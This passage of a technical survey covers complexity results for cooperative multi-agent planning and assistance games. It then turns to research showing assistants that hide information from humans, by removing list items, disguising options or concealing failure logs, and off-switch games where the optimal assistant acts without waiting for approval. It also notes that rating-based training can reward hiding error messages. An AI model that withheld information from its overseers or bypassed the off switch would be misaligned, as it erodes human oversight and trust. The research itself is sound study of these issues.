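Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with growing histories by replacing each agent's private history with a summary of fixed size. Summarizing the common information would not help much, they argue, because the growth comes from the private part. They measure a summary by two errors. Predictions of the next reward may be off by up to ε, and predictions of the next belief by up to δ. If L limits how steeply the value changes with the belief, then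 over T steps the computed value is within

T · (ε + L·δ)

of the true optimum. The error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, even though the number of histories grows exponentially. But the proof assumes that no two histories ever get the same summary, and Mao and colleagues could not calculate ε or δ for the neural network they used in practice.

Their network did rather poorly on standard tests. In one of them, Dectiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, and each hears only its own unreliable hints. Over six steps, a planner with a complete model of the problem scored 10.38 and the network scored 2.50. On a box-pushing task over seven steps, the planner scored 156.42 and the network 106.76. A simpler method, which kept a short window of recent actions and observations, did better than the network on both tasks, scoring 2.95 and 143.53. The planner had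 an advantage, since the other two methods had to learn from experience. Mao and colleagues also describe a maze where a window of four steps fails, because the agent has to count seven moves before it turns.

Arabneydi and Mahajan (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing*, drop a different assumption, that the agents know how the system works. Without this knowledge, they cannot compute the coordinator's belief. They can still keep a record of past prescriptions and common observations, which would determine the belief if they knew the model. Arabneydi and Mahajan use such records as the states of an ordinary learning problem and limit them to a finite set of size index N. If costs never exceed C per step and the discount factor is γ, the policy the agents learn is within

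2γᴺC / (1 − γ)

of the optimum. For γ = 0.9 and C = 1, N = 51 brings the error below 0.1.

The error falls exponentially with N, but the number of records can rise exponentially. With only two possible prescriptions and two possible observations at each step, there can be more than 10³⁰ records when N = 51. The method is practical when the problem has a more compact description. In Arabneydi and Mahajan's example, two devices share a radio channel, each sees only its own queue, and a transmission fails if both send at once. This problem requires only 104 records when N = 51, and in a simulation with N = 20 the devices learned an optimal strategy.

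In this method, the agents see the cost after every step. The assistant in an assistance game normally does not see the human's reward, so the game would need a different version of the method. If the assistant did see the reward, it could learn about θ directly from it.

### Nobody is the coordinator

Arabneydi and Mahajan's agents don't communicate while they learn, but they agree beforehand to run the same algorithm, break ties in the same way, and draw their experiments from a shared random number generator, so that each knows which prescription the other is trying. They also need an action, or a series of actions, that resets the system. Engineers can build all this into two radios, but not into a person.

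The exact method's coordinator is imaginary, so its plan also works only if both agents carry out prescriptions fixed in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the reduction assumes one can program both the human and the robot, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that training people to be better teachers might still help.

Adopting one half of an optimal pair is often not enough to achieve the best score, because the other half has to match. In the button example, 48 of the 256 pairs of rules are team-optimal, and a solver returns one of them. If the assistant adopts its half of that pair, only 4 of the person's 16 rules achieve the best score with it.

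Malik and colleagues simulated such mismatches in the cooking task, with three ingredients and four recipes. When the human chose ingredients in order to teach the robot and the robot expected this, they completed the right recipe every time. When the human ignored the robot's need to learn, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time, whether or not the robot expected teaching. Changing the robot's policy therefore made little difference unless the human's policy changed too.

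Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with twelve participants, most of them with a technical background, to see whether people teach without a prescription. The participants cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that did not, and knew which was which. Overall, the robot that expected teaching did only slightly better, and the difference could have been chance (p = 0.08). With five recipes, the hardest case, it was clearly more successful. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. Each task lasted only two steps, and the researchers caution that people may not behave this way in longer ones.

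## How hard it is to compute the best pair

If one designer could choose both agents' rules, as the imaginary coordinator does, the update that Malik and colleagues developed would remove the human's rules from the search. The assistant could still have far too many possible rules to list. Complexity theory can show when a more efficient algorithm could avoid searching through them all. In general, the problem becomes harder as the agents' private information grows.

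### One round, one secret

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that choosing the assistant's rule for a single round is a kind of covering problem. A rule for the assistant is a list S of action pairs (a_H, a_A), with one reply for each human action. Once the list is fixed, a human who knows θ picks the pair with the highest reward, so the value of the list is

F(S) = Σ P(θ) · max over (a_H, a_A) in S of r(a_H, a_A; θ)

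where the sum runs over all θ. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and the human's actions are buttons with no effect of their own. Each service the assistant can perform then satisfies some set of goals. With k buttons, the designer has to choose k services that together cover as many goals as possible, or the likeliest ones if some goals are more common than others.

The function F is submodular, which means that an addition helps a short list at least as much as it helps a longer list containing the short one. If S is part of S′ and x is in neither, then

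F(S ∪ {x}) − F(S) ≥ F(S′ ∪ {x}) − F(S′)

This holds because a new pair helps a person only by as much as it beats the best pair already on the list, and adding pairs to the list never makes its best pair worse.

The list may contain only one reply to each human action. This is a partition-matroid constraint, which means the items fall into separate groups and a set may include only a limited number from each. Here each group contains all possible replies to one human action, and the limit is one.

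### Six goals and two buttons

Suppose a person has one of six equally likely goals and can press one of two buttons. The assistant offers three services:

- A satisfies goals 1, 2 and 3;
- B satisfies goals 4, 5 and 6;
- C satisfies goals 2, 3, 4 and 5.

A greedy designer starts with C, the service that satisfies the most goals, and then adds whichever service satisfies the most remaining goals. Either A or B would add one goal, so the greedy choice satisfies five of the six. The best choice is A and B, which together satisfy all six.

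A search that improves one rule at a time can also get stuck at the five-goal pair. Suppose the assistant answers left with C and right with A. A person with goal 1 has to press right, and a person with goal 4 or 5 has to press left. Both buttons work for goals 2 and 3, and neither works for goal 6, so the person's choice for these three goals doesn't change the score. This gives the person eight equally good rules.

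The assistant can improve under only one of the eight rules. Under that rule, people with goals 2 and 3 press right and people with goal 6 press left, so a left press means goal 4, 5 or 6, and the assistant does better by answering it with B instead of C. With any of the other seven rules, the pair is person-by-person optimal. For example, if people with goals 2, 3 and 6 all press left, C satisfies four of the five goals a left press could mean, and B satisfies only three.

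In four of these seven cases, the assistant has another reply exactly as good as its current one. In those four, alternating best responses are sure to stay at the five-goal pair only if the assistant keeps its current reply in a tie.

### Why 63 percent is possible

When the buttons have no effect of their own, greedy choice is guaranteed to achieve a certain fraction of the optimum. Suppose the best k services satisfy m goals and the greedy designer has covered c so far. Adding the best k services would cover at least m − c more goals, so one of them would add at least (m − c)/k. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to m, and after k steps the gap is at most m(1 − 1/k)ᵏ. Greedy choice thus achieves at least 75 percent of the optimum with two buttons and at least 65 percent with ten. As k grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

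If the human's actions affect the reward directly, choosing greedily can do worse. Suppose a phone call can get the person either a taxi or a restaurant table, but a text message can get only a taxi. A greedy designer may begin by using calls for taxis. Text messages then add nothing, and the pair satisfies only one of the two goals. Using text messages for taxis and calls for tables would satisfy both.

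Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach 1 − 1/e in these games too, by solving a softened version of the problem and rounding the answer. For a single round with a known prior and rewards of 0 or 1, a simple form of this method is:

1. Give each possible reply to each human action a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights for each action add up to 1.
2. Score each goal by the total weight of the pairs that satisfy it, up to a maximum of 1.
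3. Find the weights with the highest expected score. The softened problem is concave, so standard methods solve it in polynomial time.
4. For each human action, draw one reply at random, using the weights as probabilities.

If the pairs that satisfy a goal have total weight z, the draw fails to satisfy it with probability at most e^(−z). For z up to 1, the draw therefore satisfies the goal with probability at least (1 − 1/e)z. The expected result is at least 63 percent of the softened optimum, which is never below the true optimum. For other rewards between 0 and 1, the same argument applies to each reward level separately.

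In the six-goal example, the softened optimum is 6. The solver may return weights that split each button evenly between A and B. Half of all draws then produce the best pair, and the other half assign the same service to both buttons, so the average over all draws is 4.5 goals.

This guarantee can be weak because it is a fraction of the best total reward, measured from zero. In the office-supplies game, 63 percent of the best total is about 43.8. An assistant that ignored the human's two items and always made 50 of each product would reach a higher total, 51.5.

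### Why no fast algorithm guarantees more

Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections of sets in which some k sets cover every element from collections in which no k sets cover much more than 63 percent of the elements. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such collection into an assistance game. The elements become equally likely goals, the sets become services, and the human gets k buttons. An algorithm that always achieved 64 percent of the best value would distinguish the two kinds of collection, so no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve 64 percent in every game unless P = NP.

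They prove the same limit for human and assistant algorithms that learn over repeated rounds, unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which some polynomial-time randomized algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it with at least some fixed positive probability. The condition involves RP because the proof tests the learners on randomly drawn goals. Most complexity theorists believe that both P and RP differ from NP, but nobody has proved either.

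The problem becomes hard when there are many goals, many buttons but fewer buttons than goals, and services that overlap in the goals they satisfy. With only two buttons and 1,000 services, by contrast, a computer can try all million rules for the assistant. If each service satisfies only one goal, as with the four documents, the best rule assigns the buttons to the likeliest goals. If pressing a button has no effect of its own and there are as many buttons as goals, each goal can have its own button.

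### Private information on both sides

If both agents have private information, computing the best pair of policies can be hard even for a single round in which neither sees the other's action. Chu and Halpern (2018), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, study games in which chance moves first, two players then move once each, and both receive the same payoff. They prove that deciding whether the players can achieve an average payoff of at least 1 is NP-complete.

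Their proof starts from a standard NP-complete problem called 3SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three parts, such as "x or not-y or z", and at least one part must be true. Chu and Halpern turn the list into a game:

1. Chance picks a clause and one of its three parts.
2. Player 1 sees only which variable is in that part and calls it true or false.
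3. Player 2 sees only the clause and picks one of its parts.
4. They score 3 if player 2 picked the same part as chance and player 1's call makes it true. Otherwise they score 0.

Player 2 matches chance a third of the time, so the players can average at most 1. They average 1 only if player 2 picks a true part in every clause, which is possible only when player 1's calls satisfy the whole list.

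The problem remains NP-complete even if each player's observation always narrows the situation down to three possibilities. The hardness depends on chance making the opening move, because without that move the players could just look up the highest payoff in the game. According to Chu and Halpern, finding a strategy within a fixed fraction of the optimum is also hard.

Such problems can stay hard even when costs are smooth, although allowing continuous values makes some other problems easier. A linear program, for instance, is easy to solve if its variables can be fractions but NP-hard if they must be whole numbers. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) considered static teams whose observations and actions are numbers between 0 and 1, with a cost that cannot change abruptly. They proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the best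 cost of every such team to within ε in time polynomial in 1/ε.

The proof takes a discrete team problem, in which each agent has N possible observations, and embeds it in a smooth cost function. The lowest achievable cost is then either 0 or 1/(20N⁴). An algorithm accurate enough to distinguish these values would solve the discrete problem, which is NP-complete.

### The cart problem in whole numbers

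In the corridor, the assistant sees a noisy trace of the person's action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied a version of this problem in which all positions, pushes and noise values are whole numbers and the input includes the distributions of the start and the noise. They proved that deciding whether any pair of rules keeps the cost below a given bound is NP-complete.

Their proof translates a three-dimensional matching problem into a cart problem. The matching problem has good approximation algorithms, but Olshevsky (2019), in *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, proved that the cart problem is hard even to approximate. If the cart has n equally likely starting positions and the noise has at most n² equally likely values, it is NP-hard to find rules whose cost is within a factor of n^(2−ε) of the optimum, for any ε > 0. This factor approaches n² as ε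 shrinks, and n² is a million when n is 1,000.

Suppose, for example, that a cart starts at 0 or 40, noise shifts its image by −20 or +20, and the penalty for a miss is so high that the assistant must always avoid one. If the person leaves the cart alone, an image at 20 could come from either start. If the person pushes the cart one metre, to 41, only when it starts at 40, the possible images from that start are 21 and 61. A start at 0 still gives −20 and 20, so the assistant can always tell where the cart started.

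Olshevsky uses this to encode graph colouring, in which one gives each point of a network a colour so that connected points never share one. The reduction works as follows:

1. Give each of the n points its own starting position, with wide gaps between them.
2. For every connected pair of points, include noise of plus and minus half the distance between their starting positions.
3. Set the penalty for missing above n⁵, so that any miss is too expensive.

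If the person pushes the carts of two connected points by the same amount, some image could come from either cart, so the person must push them by different amounts. Each size of push then acts as a colour. To prevent accidental overlaps between other carts, Olshevsky chooses starting positions so that no two different groups of four positions have the same sum, even when a group can include the same position more than once.

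The cost of such a plan is the average squared push. If a graph needs κ colours, the lowest cost is at most κ² and at least (κ − 2)³/(12n). For any small δ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that need at most n^δ colours from graphs that need at least n^(1−δ). The lowest cost is at most n^(2δ) for the first kind and at least about n^(2−3δ)/12 for the second. Approximating the lowest cost within a factor of n^(2−ε) is therefore NP-hard for any ε > 0, because such an approximation would distinguish the two kinds of graph when δ is small enough.

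Olshevsky also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that stays within a factor of n¹¹ of the optimum on these problems. The gap between n² and n¹¹ is wide, but the best factor achievable in polynomial time is at most polynomial in n.

Neither hardness result applies to Witsenhausen's original problem. Both proofs encode another problem in the distributions of the start and the noise, but in the original these distributions are normal and the only inputs are k and σ. Olshevsky points out that such results have no implications for the normal case, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis would also have to drop normality to extend their continuous result to the cart. With normal distributions, evenly spaced marks come within a small constant factor of the optimum. The theorems rule out a fast exact method for arbitrary distributions unless P = NP, but one could still exist for normal distributions.

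### Many rounds

When the agents act repeatedly and keep making private observations, each agent's rule must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have seen. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 possible sequences after ten steps. If the agent has two actions to choose from, there are 2^1,024, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for the last action alone.

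*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues) proves that solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, even for two agents whose observations together always reveal the state. A shorter paper of the same title (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives a simpler proof for general Dec-POMDPs.

Both proofs use a tiling problem. Given some types of square tile and a list of which types may be neighbours, can one fill an n × n board that has a particular tile in its first corner? The number n is written in binary, so a short description can specify an enormous board. In the simpler proof, the agents play the following game:

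1. Chance picks two squares on the board, one bit at a time, and shows each agent the position of only one of them.
2. Each agent names a tile for its square.
3. The agents score −1 if they named different tiles for the same square, broke a neighbour rule or put the wrong tile in the corner. Otherwise they score 0.

Neither agent knows which square the other has. They can be sure of scoring 0 only if both follow the same complete, valid tiling, so the best expected score is 0 exactly when such a tiling exists. On a board with 1,024 squares on each side, the game takes about 40 steps, but the agents have to agree on tiles for more than a million squares.

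The game must also have a short description, so its state cannot store both positions. Instead, chance alternates between the two positions, revealing the lowest bits of each coordinate first. The state then only needs to record whether the coordinates are still equal or could still differ by one, just as someone adding 1 to a long number only needs to track the carry.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman expect exact algorithms to need doubly exponential time in the worst case. According to Goldman and Zilberstein, Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that even approximating the optimum has the same complexity as finding it exactly.

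Assistance games in which θ is the only secret are probably easier, because the assistant receives no private observations. The coordinator has many possible prescriptions, but each is short, so a computer can try them one after another and reuse the same memory. If the number of steps is at most polynomial, it can find the value of the best plan in polynomial memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time. Deciding whether some plan reaches a given value is therefore in PSPACE, but it is still NP-hard because these games include the covering problem.

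### No last round

Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) cites a 1999 proof of this by Madani and colleagues, which covers both discounted and average rewards. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so the result holds for teams too.

With discounting, a finite plan can still come as close to the optimum as desired. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first 44 steps total less than 0.1, so a plan for those 44 steps can come within 0.1 of the optimum. The exact question is undecidable because the best value may be too close to the threshold for any finite plan to settle the question.

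*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm that comes within any chosen ε of the optimum in finite time. The algorithm gives each agent a small machine with a finite number of memory states, then alternates between adding states and removing or improving them without lowering the value. In practice it usually runs out of time or computer memory before it gets within ε, so the paper also gives a faster version without the guarantee.

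For average rewards, even an approximation is not always possible. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves this for a single agent that observes nothing.

A planning problem that is decidable for a single agent can also be undecidable for a team. *Distributed Synthesis in Continuous Time* (2016) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether two agents have a plan that reaches a target with probability 1. The proof uses a Dec-POMDP in which they have such a plan exactly when a given computer program runs forever. For a single agent, an algorithm can answer the corresponding question, though it may take exponential time.

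### Easier teams

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for teams that are easier to plan for. In one kind of team, each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world, and the two parts together make up the whole state. Each agent then needs to remember only the current state of its part and the time. For a robot that takes 20 steps on a grid of 100 squares, a rule has 2,000 entries, one for each square at each step. If the robot could move to any of five squares at each step, a rule based on its whole path might need about 10¹⁴ entries. Planning for these teams is NP-complete.

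If such a team also has a single joint goal and every action has the same cost, the problem is P-complete. For example, two robots that have to meet at a fixed landing site can each plan the quickest route separately. With several possible meeting places, the problem is still P-complete if neither robot ever gains by changing its destination on the way. Without the independence conditions, however, planning towards a goal is still NEXP-complete.

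These easier teams are poor models of assistance, because the independence conditions rule out signalling.

### Do worst cases matter?

Ordinary tasks may be much easier than the hardest ones, as Chu and Halpern say of their own result. One of their examples is an airline whose pilots choose their own routes but share the company's objective. They also note that people have often solved NP-complete problems in practice. Few real tasks contain a tiling problem or have noise designed to encode a graph.

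Approximate solvers give some support to this view. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) tests a new algorithm on two small problems and on the two largest in a standard collection. It compares the algorithm with FB-HSVI, which finds joint policies within a chosen ε of the optimum, and PF-MAA*, a faster heuristic for finding good policies. The new algorithm is guaranteed to converge, but convergence alone does not imply an optimal result.

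Other solvers rely on special structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) introduces IDPP, a solver for large problems in which actions have predictable results. IDPP is based on a variant of JESP, which Goldman and Zilberstein describe as finding locally optimal solutions. Such a search can stop at a pair like the one that satisfies five of six goals.

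Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that earlier algorithms for assistance games perform well in experiments but that there is no proof they learn to play optimally. Without an upper bound on the best value, a designer cannot tell from a good score how much better the best pair would be, so the computation loss remains unknown.

In one-round games, the softened problem provides such a bound. Its optimum in the six-goal example is 6, so a designer who has found only the five-goal pair knows that it is at most one goal short of the best pair. The 63 percent limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every game, so this check may show that a pair for a particular game is much closer to the optimum.

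The table lists the results by how much private information the agents have. "Short horizon" means fewer steps than states.

| Problem | Assumptions | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| One round, only the human has private information | Known prior, finite reward table | 63% of the optimum in polynomial time; guaranteeing more is NP-hard |
| The same game, learned over repeated rounds | Goals fixed before play begins | No efficient learning above 63% unless RP = NP |
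| One round, both agents have private information | Finite payoff table | NP-complete |
| The same problem with continuous observations and actions | Smooth cost | No approximation in time polynomial in 1/ε for every cost unless P = NP |
| Cart problem in whole numbers | Any distributions for start and noise | NP-complete; NP-hard to approximate within n^(2−ε) |
| Witsenhausen's original cart problem | Normal start and noise | Not covered by these theorems |
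| Many rounds, θ is the only secret | Known model, short horizon | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Many rounds, each agent has its own part of the world | Independent parts that together make up the state | NP-complete; P-complete with one joint goal and equal action costs |
| General Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents, short horizon | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP with an infinite horizon | Discounted reward | Undecidable exactly; within any ε in finite time |
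| Two agents trying to reach a target with probability 1 | No time limit | Undecidable |

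## When the assistant also has private information

In the basic assistance game, θ is the only private information. Real assistants often know things that the human does not, such as what an error log contains. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study games in which both the human and the assistant have private information. They find three reasons for an assistant to hide information from the human even when it fully shares the human's goals.

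### A game with two partial views

A partially observable assistance game (POAG) has the same states, actions, reward parameters, shared reward, prior and discount factor as the basic game. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a rule

O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A)

which gives the probability that the human observes o_H and the assistant observes o_A when their actions lead to state s′. Each agent's policy can depend only on its own observations and actions, and the human's can also depend on θ.

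Every POAG is a two-agent Dec-POMDP in which θ is a part of the state that only the human observes. Conversely, if Θ contains a single value, the human has no secret preferences, and a POAG can describe any two-agent Dec-POMDP. The two models are therefore equally general, and finding a team-optimal policy pair for a POAG is NEXP-hard.

When the assistant has private observations, the human can't always tell what it believes about θ, so the shortcuts for games where θ is the only private information, including the update of Malik and colleagues, no longer work.

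### What counts as hiding information

To compare observations, Emmons and colleagues use an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who sees the first could use it, without knowing the state, to generate the second with the right probabilities in every state. An exact temperature, for example, is strictly more informative than a report of "warm" or "cold", because someone who knows the temperature can produce the report, but someone who has only the report can't recover the temperature.

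An action by the assistant is observation-interfering if some other action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative observation, whatever the human does. The definition excludes cases where the assistant hides something only as a side effect of useful work.

An assistant with no private information never needs such actions. Suppose it is installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human chooses whether to run an experiment, which scores 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment scores −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and scores 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average score is 0.5. A team-optimal assistant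 therefore turns logging on, which reveals its failures to the human. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, which earlier work found can reward a model for hiding error messages.

### Removing items from a list

Now suppose the human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA and sees a list of the available ones. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant can remove versions from the list but cannot send a message. The pair score 1 if the human installs a version that is both available and compatible.

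Removing anything from the list is an interfering action, since the human could cross items off the full list without help. But the full list doesn't show which versions are compatible, so the human has to guess. Suppose at least one version is both available and compatible, and all 989,527 combinations of available and compatible versions that meet this condition are equally likely. A human who picks from the full list succeeds in 523,776 of them, or about 53 percent. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, every version left works, so the pair always scores 1. Every team-optimal pair therefore uses interfering actions.

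The human needs no special training for this. They can take the shortened list at face value and install anything on it.

A message channel would make the removals unnecessary, because the assistant could show the full list and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is unnecessary in every POAG if the assistant can send everything it privately observes without penalty. They expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text, because people need time to read messages and sometimes misunderstand them.

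### Why information still has value

A single decision maker never does worse with more information, because they can always ignore it. This is consistent with the human doing better with a shorter CUDA list, because the assistant uses its private knowledge to decide what to remove, and so the shorter list contains new information. A human who knows how the assistant chooses can tell from the shorter list which versions are both available and compatible, while the full list shows only which are available.

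Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which applies to the assistant's whole policy. A policy interferes if, at some step, a different rule would have the same effects on states and rewards but would give a human who knew the rule strictly more information. By this definition, removing exactly the incompatible versions is not interference.

They prove that every POAG has a team-optimal pair in which the assistant's policy does not interfere in this second sense. The argument runs as follows:

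1. Start with a team-optimal pair in which the assistant's policy interferes.
2. Replace the assistant's rule with the more informative one.
3. Let the human turn each new observation into one they might have received under the old rule, adding randomness where necessary, and respond as before.
4. The actions and rewards keep the same probabilities, so the new pair is also team-optimal.

To ensure that the replacements end, the proof selects the team-optimal rule that leaves the human least uncertain about the state.

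The resulting policy may rely on a code. In one of the paper's examples, the human sees a random number that is below zero if it is cold and above zero if it is warm. The assistant, which has better information, can replace this number with any other. Each replacement destroys the original signal, but the human can learn more under the whole policy than from that signal. The assistant could write its estimate in degrees, which a person might understand without instruction. The theorem would also allow a code in which 12 stands for −5 degrees.

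The rule that information has value also depends on all the agents being on the same team. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds an attacker who anticipates what an AI will tell a defender. In some of these games, introducing an informed AI lowers the defender's payoff in equilibrium, even though the AI and the defender have the same objective.

### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

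An assistant may also interfere because it needs information from the human. Suppose the human has to choose between a computer with an AMD processor and one with an Intel processor, and choosing their preferred brand scores 1. Later the assistant will choose a computer for them, and the pair will score 10 if it is the type the human prefers, either one built for graphics chips (GPUs) or one built for ordinary processors (CPUs). The assistant knows neither preference, and all combinations are equally likely.

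Both computers on offer now are CPU machines, but the assistant can make one look like a GPU machine. The pair have three main options:

- The assistant shows the truth and the human picks the preferred brand. The assistant learns nothing about the preferred type and has to guess later, so the average is 1 + 5 = 6.
- The assistant disguises one computer, and the human picks the type they prefer. They get their preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant learns the type, so the average is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.
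- The assistant shows the truth, and the human picks the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU", whatever the brands. The average is again 10.5.

The last option is team-optimal and involves no interference, but it requires a strange code in which the human ignores the brands they are choosing between. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every team-optimal pair of policies for this game, either the assistant interferes, by both definitions, or the human gives up immediate reward to send information.

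A channel from the human to the assistant helps, but one from the assistant to the human doesn't, because the missing information is the human's. When both agents have private information, channels in both directions are enough, even for a human who takes every observation at face value and acts only on immediate reward. Emmons and colleagues still think the disguise can be useful when an assistant has many decisions to make and asking about each one would be tiresome.

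### Sparing the human a close decision

Interference can also help a human who makes mistakes, even if neither agent has private information. Suppose a command has two flags. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual page, which gives both values, or a summary, which identifies the better flag but gives no values. A human who reads the summary therefore expects the better flag to be worth 4.

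The human chooses each flag with probability proportional to exp(β·value), as in the model of human error that Malik and colleagues used. With β = 1, a human who reads the summary picks the worse flag about 1.8 percent of the time. A human who reads the manual page almost never picks the worse flag when the better flag is worth 7, but does so 27 percent of the time when the better flag is worth only 1. The average score is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual page.

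The summary loses this advantage when the human makes many more mistakes. In this example, the manual page is better when β is below about 0.77. At β = 0.1, the manual page averages 2.60 and the summary averages 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove that for small enough β, extra information never lowers the score in a single decision of this kind. For large β, the assistant should withhold extra information that shows only how much better the best action is, but share information that shows which action is best.

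| Reason to interfere | Does optimal human play remove it? | Channel that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the assistant's private information | No | Assistant to human |
| Learning the human's preferences | Yes | Human to assistant |
| Sparing the human a close decision | Yes | None, since neither agent has a secret to share |

### How much to hide

Hiding something can also destroy information that the human needs. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human picks one of the rest, favouring those with a high first attribute. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second attributes,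 counting any it cannot see as 0.5.

The researchers estimated the average score in each setting from 30,000 simulated trials. In one comparison, the assistant saw the second attribute of two products, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. At β = 0.01, the human chose almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself. With larger β, hiding too many products wasted more of what the human knew.

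In another comparison, the assistant saw anywhere from none to all five of the second attributes. When it saw none, hiding each additional product lowered the score. The number of products worth hiding increased as the assistant saw more of the attributes.

If the human always picks the visible product with the highest first attribute, the averages have exact formulas. With m products visible, the chosen product's first attribute averages m/(m + 1). Its second attribute averages 1/2 if the assistant sees none of the products' second attributes and (11 − m)/12 if it sees all five.

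| Products hidden | Assistant sees none | Assistant sees two | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 |

Hiding products raises the score here by at most about 6 percent, and an assistant that knows nothing loses a quarter of the score by hiding four. But when the human picks at random, an assistant that sees two attributes raises the average from 1 to 1.208 by hiding four. The experiment involved no people, and Emmons and colleagues say other games may show different trends.

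### When the human's beliefs stay accurate

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because the human's beliefs can stay calibrated. Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, the things the human considers 70 percent likely are true 70 percent of the time. A human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can treat the assistant as part of the environment and update by Bayes' rule. Interference then makes the human less certain but not systematically wrong. If the assistant changes its policy between games, the human also needs to know its first policy and how it makes changes. Calibrated probabilities over the policies the assistant might have are enough if the human doesn't know the exact one.

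Suppose an installation works 80 percent of the time, and the assistant shows success messages but hides failures. A human who knows this reads an empty log as a failure and doesn't run the experiment. With the earlier payoffs of 1 and −2, the average score is 0.8. Another human thinks the log is sometimes empty regardless of the outcome, so when they see an empty log, they still believe there is an 80 percent chance the installation worked. They run the experiment, lose 2 points every time the log is empty, and average 0.4.

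A false belief can also do no immediate harm. A human who assumes the shortened CUDA list is complete makes the right choice but wrongly concludes that the missing versions are unavailable. This could mislead them when they set up another machine.

### The off switch with private information

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an assistant can take a single proposed action, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off. In the original game, a rational human knows everything the assistant knows, so in at least one team-optimal pair of policies, the assistant always waits.

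*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent private observations. In its main example, a human wants to delete files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The assistant knows whether its code is for old or new systems. All four combinations are equally likely, and switching the assistant off scores 0.

| | Old code | New code |
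|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The team-optimal assistant runs old code immediately and waits when the code is new. The human still allows code only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. A planner who knew both facts would average 2, so the information loss is 1/4.

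Waiting is a signal in this pair because it tells the human that the code is new. More information for either agent never lowers the value of the team-optimal pair, but it can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues show this with three versions and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

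If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the team-optimal assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full version number, they can allow code B on version 1.1 and block it on 1.0. Those decisions would be wrong for code A, so the assistant runs code A without waiting. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the human can no longer stop code A.

Giving the assistant less information or a narrow message channel can also make it wait less. (In the printed example for the channel, always waiting ties with the plan that Garber and colleagues call optimal, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie.) If the assistant can send everything it knows, some team-optimal pair of policies again has it always wait.

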